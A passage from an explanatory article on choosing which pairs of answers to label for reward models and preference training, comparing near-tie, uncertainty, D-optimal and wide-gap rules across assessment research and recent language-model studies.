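Real essays showed the same effect. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found a reported reliability of 0.97 for an adaptive session. When judges compared every pair in a subset of the essays, the reliability was 0.82. A separate non-adaptive session reached only 0.70, but its scores agreed slightly better with examiners' marks than the adaptive scores did. (The journal version revised the last two reliabilities to 0.84 and 0.72.) Kimbell reports a clearer discrepancy from the International Baccalaureate, where two panels judged the same essays. The reported reliability was 0.95, so the panels' rankings should have correlated at about 0.95, but they correlated at 0.64.

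The software's developers responded by making the pairing less adaptive. In 2018 Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended gaps of 1.5 to 2.5 between the paired pieces, and at least 12 to 15 rounds before trusting the reliability figure. This gives up much of the original benefit, because a pair with a gap of 1.5 provides 60% of the information from an evenly matched pair, and one with a gap of 2.5 provides 28%. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic, random pairs provide about 50% on average. With accurate estimates, a gap of 2.5 would then be less informative than random pairing. According to Kimbell, Bramley asked whether adaptivity is worth it when random pairing gives a secure result a little more slowly.

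Better estimation may solve part of the problem. In *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, Hamilton and Tawn (2024) simulated 100 items over 20 rounds, with random or Swiss pairing, and compared four ways of pulling extreme scores towards the middle. All four greatly reduced the bias under random pairing, but only one did so under Swiss pairing.

The usual adjustment depends on an item's share of wins, and adaptive pairing keeps that share near half even for excellent items. Suppose an item would win 90% of comparisons against the whole field but has won only 12 of 20 against its equals. The usual method lowers its tally by 0.06 wins. The method that worked uses the item's predicted win rate against the whole field and lowers the tally by 0.24. Hamilton and Tawn also propose a bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias by simulation and removes most of it.

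A developer who labels pairs adaptively faces a similar risk when evaluating the resulting reward model. The safest check is to test it on a separate set of randomly chosen pairs, because the selection rule cannot have distorted that set.

### Disagreement between models and gaps in the features

To apply these rules to a reward model, a developer needs a measure of how uncertain its scores are. A single network gives each answer a score with no margin of error. One solution is to train several reward models from different starting points and label the pairs on which their predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where people compared short clips of simulated robots and video games.

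Disagreement between models measures uncertainty about scores. If every model predicts 50%, the outcome is unpredictable but the models agree, so the pair is not chosen. If one model predicts 90% and another 10%, their average is also 50%, but a human label would help show which model is right. The expected information gain is 0 bits in the first case and 0.53 bits in the second. However, models built on the same language model may share its blind spots. If none of them has a feature for factual accuracy, they can all agree on a wrong prediction.

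The other approach calculates uncertainty from the network's features, which number 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter language models that Liu and colleagues list. Each label adds information only about the features on which the two answers differ. Suppose a developer has 400 labels on close pairs that differ by one unit in length, and four on close pairs that differ by one unit in how well they cite sources. The variance of the estimated weight is 1/100 for length and 1 for sourcing. A new pair that differs in sourcing is then 100 times as valuable as an equally close pair that differs in length.

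This also shows why closeness in score alone is a bad rule for choosing pairs of texts. Two paraphrases of the same answer are almost certain to tie, but their features hardly differ, so the label has little effect on any weight. Halving the difference in features cuts the information to a quarter. Near ties are useful when the answers differ a great deal, as with a short answer with sources and a long one without.

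### A near-tie design with a guarantee

D-optimal designs aim to estimate all the weights well, and G-optimal designs aim to estimate all the gaps well. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a developer mainly needs the right winner in each pair. A wide margin of error on a gap is harmless if the whole interval lies on one side of zero, because the winner is then clear. For each pair, their simpler method subtracts the size of the estimated gap from its margin of error, then selects the pair with the highest result for labelling. The table gives three invented pairs.

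| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Zhao and Jun's rule selects Q for labelling. A rule that targets the widest margin would select P, whose winner is already clear, and one that targets the smallest gap would select R, which is already known to be nearly tied.

Their rule can save many labels when only a few pairs are close. In their illustration, d pairs share no features, and one has a small gap ε while the rest have a gap of 1. Reducing every margin equally takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Pairs of real answers share features, so the saving would usually be smaller.

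A second, more elaborate method has a label-complexity guarantee, meaning a limit on how many labels it needs to identify every winner in the pool with a chosen level of confidence. The main term in the limit is

ρ* = min over designs of max over pairs of (v / gap²)

Here v is the variance of a pair's estimated gap, per label collected, under the design. The formula selects the design that is best for the hardest pair, the one whose estimate is least precise relative to its gap. Zhao and Jun also prove that no equally dependable method can improve on this term by more than a constant factor. This factor is about 2.8 if the largest gap in the pool is 3, and about 51 if it is 6.

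The full guarantee is far from practical for a reward model. With 4,096 features, a pool of 160,000 pairs and a 5% risk of failure, the formula for the opening phase alone requires more than 600 billion labels. Such formulas usually far overestimate the number needed, so the method might work with far fewer labels, but the proof would no longer apply. The proof also assumes that the features are fixed, that they capture the true reward, and that no pair is exactly tied.

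As in school assessment, standard confidence intervals are invalid when earlier labels determine which pairs to label next. To avoid this problem, Zhao and Jun set the adaptively collected labels aside at the end, label all the selected pairs again, and fit the final model to the new labels. This roughly doubles the number of labels needed in the main phase and requires independent judgments on pairs that raters may have seen before.

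A further objection to the goal of identifying every winner is that it uses the most labels on the pairs where a mistake matters least. Reducing the standard error of the estimated gap between two scores to half the gap takes about 20 labels if the gap is 1, and about 1,600 if it is 0.1. Yet it makes very little difference if a chatbot gives the slightly worse of two nearly equal answers. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores, which matter most for pairs that count as settled under this design.

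Near ties have a different advantage if no single scale fits. When the log-odds around a loop of three pairs don't cancel, the best-fitting model, for modest gaps, spreads the remainder across the pairs in inverse proportion to how often each appears. Labelling close pairs more often therefore shifts error to the lopsided pairs, where it is less likely to reverse an order. In Xing's three-item example, labelling all pairs equally produces the wrong order. Allocating labels in proportion to p(1 − p) would give each close pair 2.3 times as many labels as the lopsided pair and produce the correct order, but would make the estimated gap for the lopsided pair less accurate.

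### New answers instead of a fixed list

A school has a fixed set of portfolios, and each comparison improves the estimate for a portfolio that will appear again. A new chatbot answer has no earlier comparisons, so the reward model has to predict from its text whether a comparison will be close, and early in training those predictions are poor. Adaptive assessment also starts with random pairs because its estimates are poor in the first rounds. A developer similarly needs labels for some randomly chosen pairs before the estimates are good enough to guide the choice.

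Developers also send pairs to raters in batches, because waiting for each label before choosing the next pair would leave most raters idle. Choosing the 1,000 highest-ranked pairs independently can then fill a batch with near-duplicates. D-optimal design can avoid this by updating v after each selection, before any label arrives. For example, a near tie with v = 2 has a value of 0.5. Once it is in the batch, v falls to 1.33 for any pair with the same feature differences, and that pair's value falls to 0.33. A pair that differs in some other way may now rank higher.

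Zhao and Jun assume a fixed pool with two answers to each prompt. In practice the developer can generate more answers, which widens the choice but also changes what the pool needs to cover. A pool that covers last month's answers well may miss a newer pattern in the chatbot's answers. Disagreement and feature-based rules can detect such a pattern if the network represents it as new. A rule based only on how close the two answers' scores are cannot detect it, because an unfamiliar answer may get a confidently high or low score.

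### When raters barely perceive the difference

An even split can also mean that raters missed a difference, as in Xing's model of attention. If β is their sensitivity to the difference that careful study would reveal, one label's information about that difference is

β² p(1 − p)

With β = 0.3, a tie yields 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0225. That is half the 0.045 from the pair with a gap of 3, assuming that raters judge that pair with a sensitivity of 1. A rule based on p(1 − p) would still rate the tie 5.5 times higher. The tie is the better choice only if β is above about 0.43.

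Xing distinguishes between how random a label is and how much information it contains about quality. At β = 0 and with no bias, the label is a fair coin flip, so it has the maximum entropy of one bit but contains no information about quality. At β = 0.3, if the true difference typically varies by about one unit, a label still has nearly one bit of entropy but only about 0.016 bits of information about the difference. The selection rule cannot correct for this by itself, because the labels reveal only the product of the sensitivity β and the difference. Xing concludes that active selection cannot replace raters' attention. Giving raters more time or a fact-checking tool could raise β, whereas choosing different pairs does not change any pair's β.

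The rules fail in different ways when a flaw is hard to see. A rule that selects pairs with unpredictable outcomes may keep selecting the same kind of pair indefinitely, because the labels keep looking random. Rules based on uncertain scores stop selecting such pairs after enough labels, but by then the reward model will have learned with confidence that the two answers are equally good, which may be the worse failure when the flaw is a subtle medical error.

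### Reversed labels on close pairs

Wrong labels may also do more harm on close pairs. Wu trained small reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing 30% of the training labels and compared their preferences on held-out pairs with those of a model trained on the original labels. The table gives the results for a network with 86 million parameters.

| Labels reversed | Preferences that changed |
|---|---|
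| 30%, pairs with the largest margins | 23% |
| 30%, random pairs | 20% |
| 30%, pairs with the smallest margins | 40% |
| 50%, random pairs | 44% |

Reversing the labels with the smallest margins did almost as much damage as reversing a random half of all labels, which is equivalent to assigning every label at random. A 2-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Wu attributes this to small-margin pairs contributing disproportionately to what a reward model learns.

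That explanation is incomplete. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing the labels on true ties should have almost no effect, because raters are equally likely to choose either option. Reversing the labels on a pair that people split 95 to 5, however, turns a strong preference into its opposite. The pairs with the smallest margins therefore probably included many on which raters had a real preference that the margin did not reflect. Wu does not explain how the margins were calculated, so we cannot tell from the experiment why those pairs mattered so much.

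Wu's experiment is still a reason for caution when selecting pairs by a model's margin. This rule sends raters the close pairs, where wrong labels did the most damage in the experiment and where raters are most likely to follow a shared bias, such as a liking for length. Random carelessness is less dangerous than Wu's systematic reversals, because it weakens a preference without inverting it. A bias that pushes the labels of many close pairs in the same direction would be more like those reversals, and collecting more labels from the same raters would reinforce it.

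## Does choosing pairs beat random choice for reward models

Active pair selection has beaten random choice in some experiments but not in others. It has helped most when the candidate answers varied widely in quality, and little or not at all when they all came from one well-trained chatbot. None of the best-performing selection rules were based only on how close a pair was to a tie.

### Video clips and Reddit summaries

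In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players with labels on the pairs where several reward models disagreed most. They called this selection rule a crude approximation, and some tasks went better when they chose pairs at random instead. That comparison used labels computed from each task's true score, so it did not test how well people judge the chosen pairs. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimated that the rule helped on about three quarters of the tasks.

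Later work on simulated robots also found gains, some of them small. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), choosing pairs by disagreement between models beat random choice on a running task, most clearly when training began with 50 random labels. With 25, the models were probably too poor for their disagreement to be informative, and 100 were enough to train a good reward model without any selection. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain from picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. Random choice achieved most of that performance, and the amount of behaviour shown in each clip mattered more than which clips people compared.

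Gleave and Irving tried the idea on language, using the human choices between summaries that OpenAI researchers had published in 2020. Because the labels already existed, they could replay them. At each step their program drew 16 pairs at random, picked the one that its rule rated most informative, and looked up the stored label. They tested three rules:

- choose the pair closest to a tie;
- choose the pair on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most;
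- pick one model from the ensemble at random and take the item it scores highest.

After 4,096 labels, none of the three predicted held-out choices significantly better than random selection.

The researchers attribute the near-tie rule's results to people disagreeing much more about some pairs of summaries than others, so that the rule keeps selecting pairs whose labels are nearly random. Choosing pairs by disagreement within an ensemble should avoid this problem, but the models in their ensemble all started from the same language model and were probably too alike. When the researchers generated labels with known probabilities, the ensemble's disagreement had a correlation of at most 0.36 with its actual error. They also pointed out that their pool contained only existing pairs, and that new summaries might have produced more informative pairs.

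Gleave and Irving suggested training several separate language models, which takes a lot of compute. Some later researchers instead froze a single language model and estimated uncertainty using a small network on top of it.

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, chose pairs for training chatbots with DPO, using an automated judge in place of people. DPO implies a score for each answer, based on how much more probable training has made that answer. Their rule considers both how unpredictable the chatbot's answers to a prompt are and how far apart the implied scores of a pair are. They reported gains over random selection. Two studies in 2026 tested versions of this rule and reached different conclusions.

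### Classical designs on frozen features

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight ways of choosing pairs, including random choice, near ties, widest estimated gaps and two versions of D-optimal design. They used prompts from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, with ten answers to each. In every round, they used each method to choose between 125 and 1,000 pairs for labelling from 20,000 candidates, then retrained a small reward model on features from one of three language models.

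They tested each reward model on 500 new answers to each of 2,000 prompts, measuring how well it ordered the answers and how good its top choice was. The D-optimal rules did best with all three language models and on both kinds of prompt. Their results also varied less between runs than those of the other rules, several of which were unstable. D-optimal selection worked better with small batches and frequent retraining, and retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes.

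When the rules could also pair answers to different prompts, the reward model learned more per label under every rule, and the near-tie rule improved most. This makes sense because two answers to different prompts can have similar scores and still differ in many features, whereas two near-tied answers to the same prompt may be close to paraphrases.

The labels in this experiment came from existing reward models, which give each answer a single score. The simulated rater therefore had a single latent scale, as D-optimal design assumes. The experiment does not test how well the design works when raters differ or their preferences form cycles.

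Zhao and Jun also replayed stored human labels to test selection rules. They took pairs from HH-RLHF, computed features with a frozen 2-billion-parameter model, and labelled 50 pairs at a time. Their rule subtracts the estimated gap from its margin of error. On average over 50 runs, models trained on the pairs it chose predicted held-out choices better than models trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other rules. D-optimal design improved quickly and then levelled off. The near-tie rule started slowly but nearly caught up with theirs.

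Each trained reward model also picked the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and two much larger reward models rated the picks. The ratings favoured Zhao and Jun's rule over all five alternatives, but some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones.

The near-tie rule can do worse than random choice, as an artificial example from Zhao and Jun shows. Of its 100 pairs, 40 had small gaps and differed in nearly the same way. The rule used most of its labels on those 40, and these labels gave little information about the features that distinguished the other 60. It determined far fewer winners with confidence than random choice did.

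### Two answers out of thirty

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested the rules on more varied answers. Thirty language models from 12 families each answered about 60,000 prompts, and a rule picked two of the 30 answers to each prompt. A large language model scored answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the answer in each pair with the higher average counted as the preferred one.

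The researchers used each rule's dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a chatbot of the same size by DPO. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The chatbot column averages four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The researchers regard differences below 0.8 points for chatbots and 2 points for reward models as noise.

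| Rule | Pair it selects | Chatbot | Reward model (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two answers | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | the best of four random answers and one of the other three | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| MaxMin | the best and worst of all 30, after scoring every answer | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | a large model's answer and a small model's, with no scoring | +13.7 | +10.0 |
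| InfoMax | the pair with the most uncertain win probability | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | two answers that could each be the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | a likely winner and its strongest challenger | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | one answer that could be the best and one that could be the worst | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | the pair with the widest plausible gap | +12.0 | +33.9 |

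DeltaUCB and DRTS, the researchers' own rules, produced reward models 6.1 and 3.4 points more accurate than random choice did. InfoMax, which chooses pairs by uncertainty alone, gained 1.9 points, just within the noise. The two rules that search for the best answer did about five points worse than random choice. Melikidze and colleagues explain that these rules often compare two strong answers, which gives a weak and noisy training signal, while a wide gap in quality gives a clear one.

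Choosing pairs saved far more labels for chatbots than for reward models. A chatbot trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection, a saving of about a third.

The two rules also did well on three other collections of prompts, but for two of them the original preference pairs still produced better reward models. One of those two collections consists of pairs curated for reward modelling, and the other includes those pairs. Random choice also became more competitive when two alternatives to DPO were used for training, provided the dataset was large.

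These savings are only in labels. Generating 30 answers to each prompt takes a lot of computation, which Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge their method does not reduce.

### Questions with a correct answer

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested pair selection on mathematics and physics questions in *COACT*. The chatbot wrote eight solutions to each question. The method paired a solution that reached the most common final answer with one that reached the least common, and treated the first as better unless a label reversed this. GPT-5, which could see the correct answer, labelled 300 pairs in each of four rounds. The table gives the chatbots' accuracy after the last round.

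| Chatbot and test | Random | Entropy | Preference certainty | Both combined | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 34.6% | 36.6% | 37.3% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 12.1% | 12.9% | 11.1% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, WebInstruct | 9.6% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 70.9% | 70.1% | 70.5% | 70.2% | 75.7% |
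| Qwen3 4B, WebInstruct | 44.1% | 47.8% | 51.3% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

The three middle columns are based on Muldrew and colleagues' criteria. Combining the two criteria beat random choice in five of the six rows, by 1.0 to 8.4 points. Some of these differences may be noise, since accuracy varied a good deal between rounds. With random labels, for example, Llama's score on WebInstruct fell from 7.7% before training to 4.7% after two rounds and then rose to 9.6%.

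CoAct led in every row, but besides selecting pairs, it also trains on pairs that the chatbot itself labels when its eight solutions mostly agree, and on new questions that the chatbot writes. Without these two additions, the Llama model scored 36.4% on GSM8K, 12.0% on MATH and 13.5% on WebInstruct. Selection alone therefore accounts for 1.8 points of CoAct's 9.0-point lead over random choice on GSM8K, none of its lead on MATH, and 3.9 of 6.4 points on WebInstruct.

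Methods that select pairs by uncertainty miss the mistakes a model makes confidently, and one part of the selection rule in CoAct addresses this. CoAct takes the questions on which the chatbot's solutions agree and sends GPT-5 the ones least similar to questions the chatbot is known to have answered correctly. On GSM8K, 83% of the pairs selected this way were wrong.

The studies also describe the preference-certainty rule in contradictory ways. Xu and colleagues say it selects pairs on which the chatbot is least confident, which would be near ties. Shen and colleagues say Muldrew and colleagues' original rule selects the pairs with the widest estimated gaps. If both descriptions are accurate, the good results in the table come from a rule that does nearly the opposite of the original.

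### New answers from the chatbot in training

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, used the wide-gap version. They fine-tuned four chatbots, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, by online DPO, in which the chatbot writes new answers throughout training. Active selection chose the prompts on which the chatbot's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the widest gaps in implied score. The prompts came from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and the labels came from reward models or versions of GPT-5. The same judge that labelled the pairs then measured how often it preferred the trained chatbot's answers to its answers before DPO.

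The researchers report average win rates over three runs for 27 combinations of chatbot, task and judge. The table shows how often each method had the higher average.

| Judge | Combinations | Active selection higher | Random choice higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 9 | 5 | 4 |
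| GPT-5 models | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit, but their results are somewhat less favourable to it than that. In six of active selection's ten wins, the average for random choice included at least one run that had apparently collapsed, meaning the chatbot had lost much of its general ability. In the other four, active selection led by two points or less. Random choice sometimes led by a wide margin even when no run had collapsed. For instance, when GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, Qwen3's win rate was 85% with random pairs and 66% with actively selected ones.

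The collapses also show why a win rate is a poor measure on its own. During one training run with Gemma 2B and the Beaver judge, the answers shrank until all were empty, yet the win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. On the harmlessness task, Gemma's average accuracy fell by about 10 points with random pairs under Beaver and 12 under DeBERTa, but hardly fell with selected pairs under either judge. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilise training for fragile models.

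The evidence for that is weak. Average accuracy fell by nine points or more in six of the 27 combinations with random choice and in three with active selection. Most of these drops seem to come from one bad run out of three, so the difference could easily be chance.

If the stabilising effect is real, it may come from slower learning. When a label confirms a wide gap, DPO changes the chatbot very little because the loss is nearly flat there. A rule that keeps choosing pairs with wide gaps would leave the chatbot closer to where it started, with less improvement and less damage. That would fit the results with GPT-5-mini on harmlessness, where random choice gave higher win rates for all three chatbots and active selection gave better benchmark accuracy.

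Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random choice, because the chatbot had to generate and score extra answers. This extra time is a strong objection when a reward model supplies labels almost for free. With human raters, the extra three minutes of computing could cost less than the labels active selection saves, if it saves any.

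### Six designs compared

The experiments on language differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Study | Source of the pairs | Source of the labels | Measure | Result against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | fixed pool of summaries | people, replayed | reward-model accuracy | no gain |
| Shen and colleagues | ten answers per prompt | reward models | ordering of answers, best of 500 | D-optimal rules better |
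| Zhao and Jun | fixed pool from HH-RLHF | people, replayed | reward-model accuracy, best of eight | gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 models per prompt | a language model | reward-model accuracy, chatbot quality | better with wide gaps, worse for rules that seek the best answer |
| Xu and colleagues | chatbot in training | GPT-5 with correct answers | chatbot accuracy | usually a gain |
| Oh and colleagues | chatbot in training | reward models and GPT-5 | chatbot win rate | no gain, often worse |

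The same pairs can produce a good chatbot and a poor reward model. DeltaQwen, for example, always treats a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's answer. Such pairs need no labelling and contain almost no information about what raters prefer, yet they produced the best chatbot and by far the worst reward model in the *ActiveUltraFeedback* table. DPO makes preferred answers more probable, so a chatbot can improve by learning from good answers even when the labels are entirely predictable. A better chatbot is therefore weak evidence that a rule for choosing pairs found informative labels.

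This also helps explain why wide gaps worked for Melikidze and colleagues but not for Oh and colleagues, although both used DPO. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 models to choose from, so the preferred answer could come from a model much larger than the chatbot in training. Oh and colleagues used online DPO, where both answers come from the chatbot in training, so even the better one is something it could already write.

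### When a wide gap teaches more than a tie

Near ties are the most informative pairs if the answers in every pair differ equally in their features. But answers whose features differ more also tend to have wider gaps in reward, so the most informative pairs may not be near ties.

Suppose that only factual accuracy matters to raters, and that each extra unit of accuracy adds 1 to the log-odds of a choice. For a pair that differs by t units, the information in one label about how much accuracy matters is

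t² p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the rater chooses the more accurate answer.

| Difference in accuracy (t) | Choice of the more accurate answer | Information in one label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |

A tie is useless here, because comparing two equally accurate answers cannot show whether raters care about accuracy. The best pair is one on which raters agree 92% of the time. With several features, a tie can still be informative if the differences between the answers offset each other.

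So neither closeness nor width is a reliable rule by itself. D-optimal design uses both parts of the formula, which may be why it did well for Shen and colleagues. DeltaUCB chooses the widest plausible gap, but early in training many of those gaps will turn out to be moderate, so the method is less extreme than it sounds. Oh and colleagues tested a rule that chooses the widest estimated gap and ignores uncertainty about it. Their results count against that rule, but they did not test near ties or D-optimal design.

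### How strong is the random baseline?

When most candidate pairs are about equally informative, no selection rule can do much better than random choice. Gleave and Irving suggest this as a possible reason for their result. Oh and colleagues make a similar argument about fresh answers, which already match what the chatbot currently writes and so give a useful signal however the pairs are chosen.

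The chatbot's starting ability also matters. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the best and worst methods finished 9.0 points apart on GSM8K for Llama 3 but only 1.3 points apart for Qwen3, which had scored 88% before training.

Beating random choice does not show why a rule works. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) calls random selection the minimum control for a rule based on disagreement between judges. Judges may disagree most about hard prompts, in which case any method of finding hard prompts would work equally well. The paper also proposes a control group of prompts with the same range of initial scores, chosen without regard to disagreement, but its pilot compared the rule only with random selection.

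The MaxMin rule serves a similar purpose in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. It uses scores for all 30 answers but no uncertainty estimates, and its reward model was about as accurate as the one from DRTS. Much of the benefit of DRTS therefore seems to come from pairing answers that differ widely in quality. Its uncertainty estimates are still useful, because with them DRTS can find such pairs without scoring every answer.

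### What changes when people do the labelling

None of these six studies collected new human labels for the pairs a rule selected. Two reused existing human labels, and four used labels from models. Reusing human labels keeps real disagreement between raters in the data, but it cannot show whether raters would become tired or careless if most of their comparisons were close.

Labels from models are also more consistent than labels from people. A reward model cannot produce a cycle of preferences, and neither can a judge that scores each answer separately, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about selection when no single scale fits the preferences, which is when the choice of pairs can change the scores that training converges to. They also don't account for the instability of human labels.

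Comparing methods by the number of labels may overstate the benefit of seeking near ties, because close decisions usually take longer, as they did with the tilted bars. If raters slow down similarly over chatbot answers, the extra time could cancel much of the modest gain that near ties offer on a dataset like HH-RLHF. A fair test would allow the same number of paid rater hours for seeking near ties as for choosing pairs at random.

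It would also have to decide who labels which pair. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the rater together with the pair, based on how closely each rater's choices follow the underlying reward. Since inattentive raters' labels on near ties contain little information, giving the closest pairs to the most careful raters might help more than refining the rule that finds those pairs. Most such methods assume a rater is equally reliable on every subject, which is unlikely if the prompts range from poetry to tax law.

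### Ranking a fixed list of chatbots

Chatbot Arena has an easier problem than reward modelling because it compares the same models repeatedly. Its operators favour pairs where another vote would most reduce uncertainty. In 2024 they reported that random sampling needed about 54% more votes than this method to estimate the win rates between models to a given precision, but only about 5% more to estimate the models' Bradley-Terry scores.

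The difference probably arises because a separate win rate for each pair can be learned only from votes on that pair, whereas a model's score uses its votes against every opponent. Once the models are connected on a single scale, the choice of the next pair matters less. A reward model shares information between answers only through their features. If random pairs seldom differ in a feature that raters care about, choosing pairs can therefore save more labels than it does on a leaderboard.
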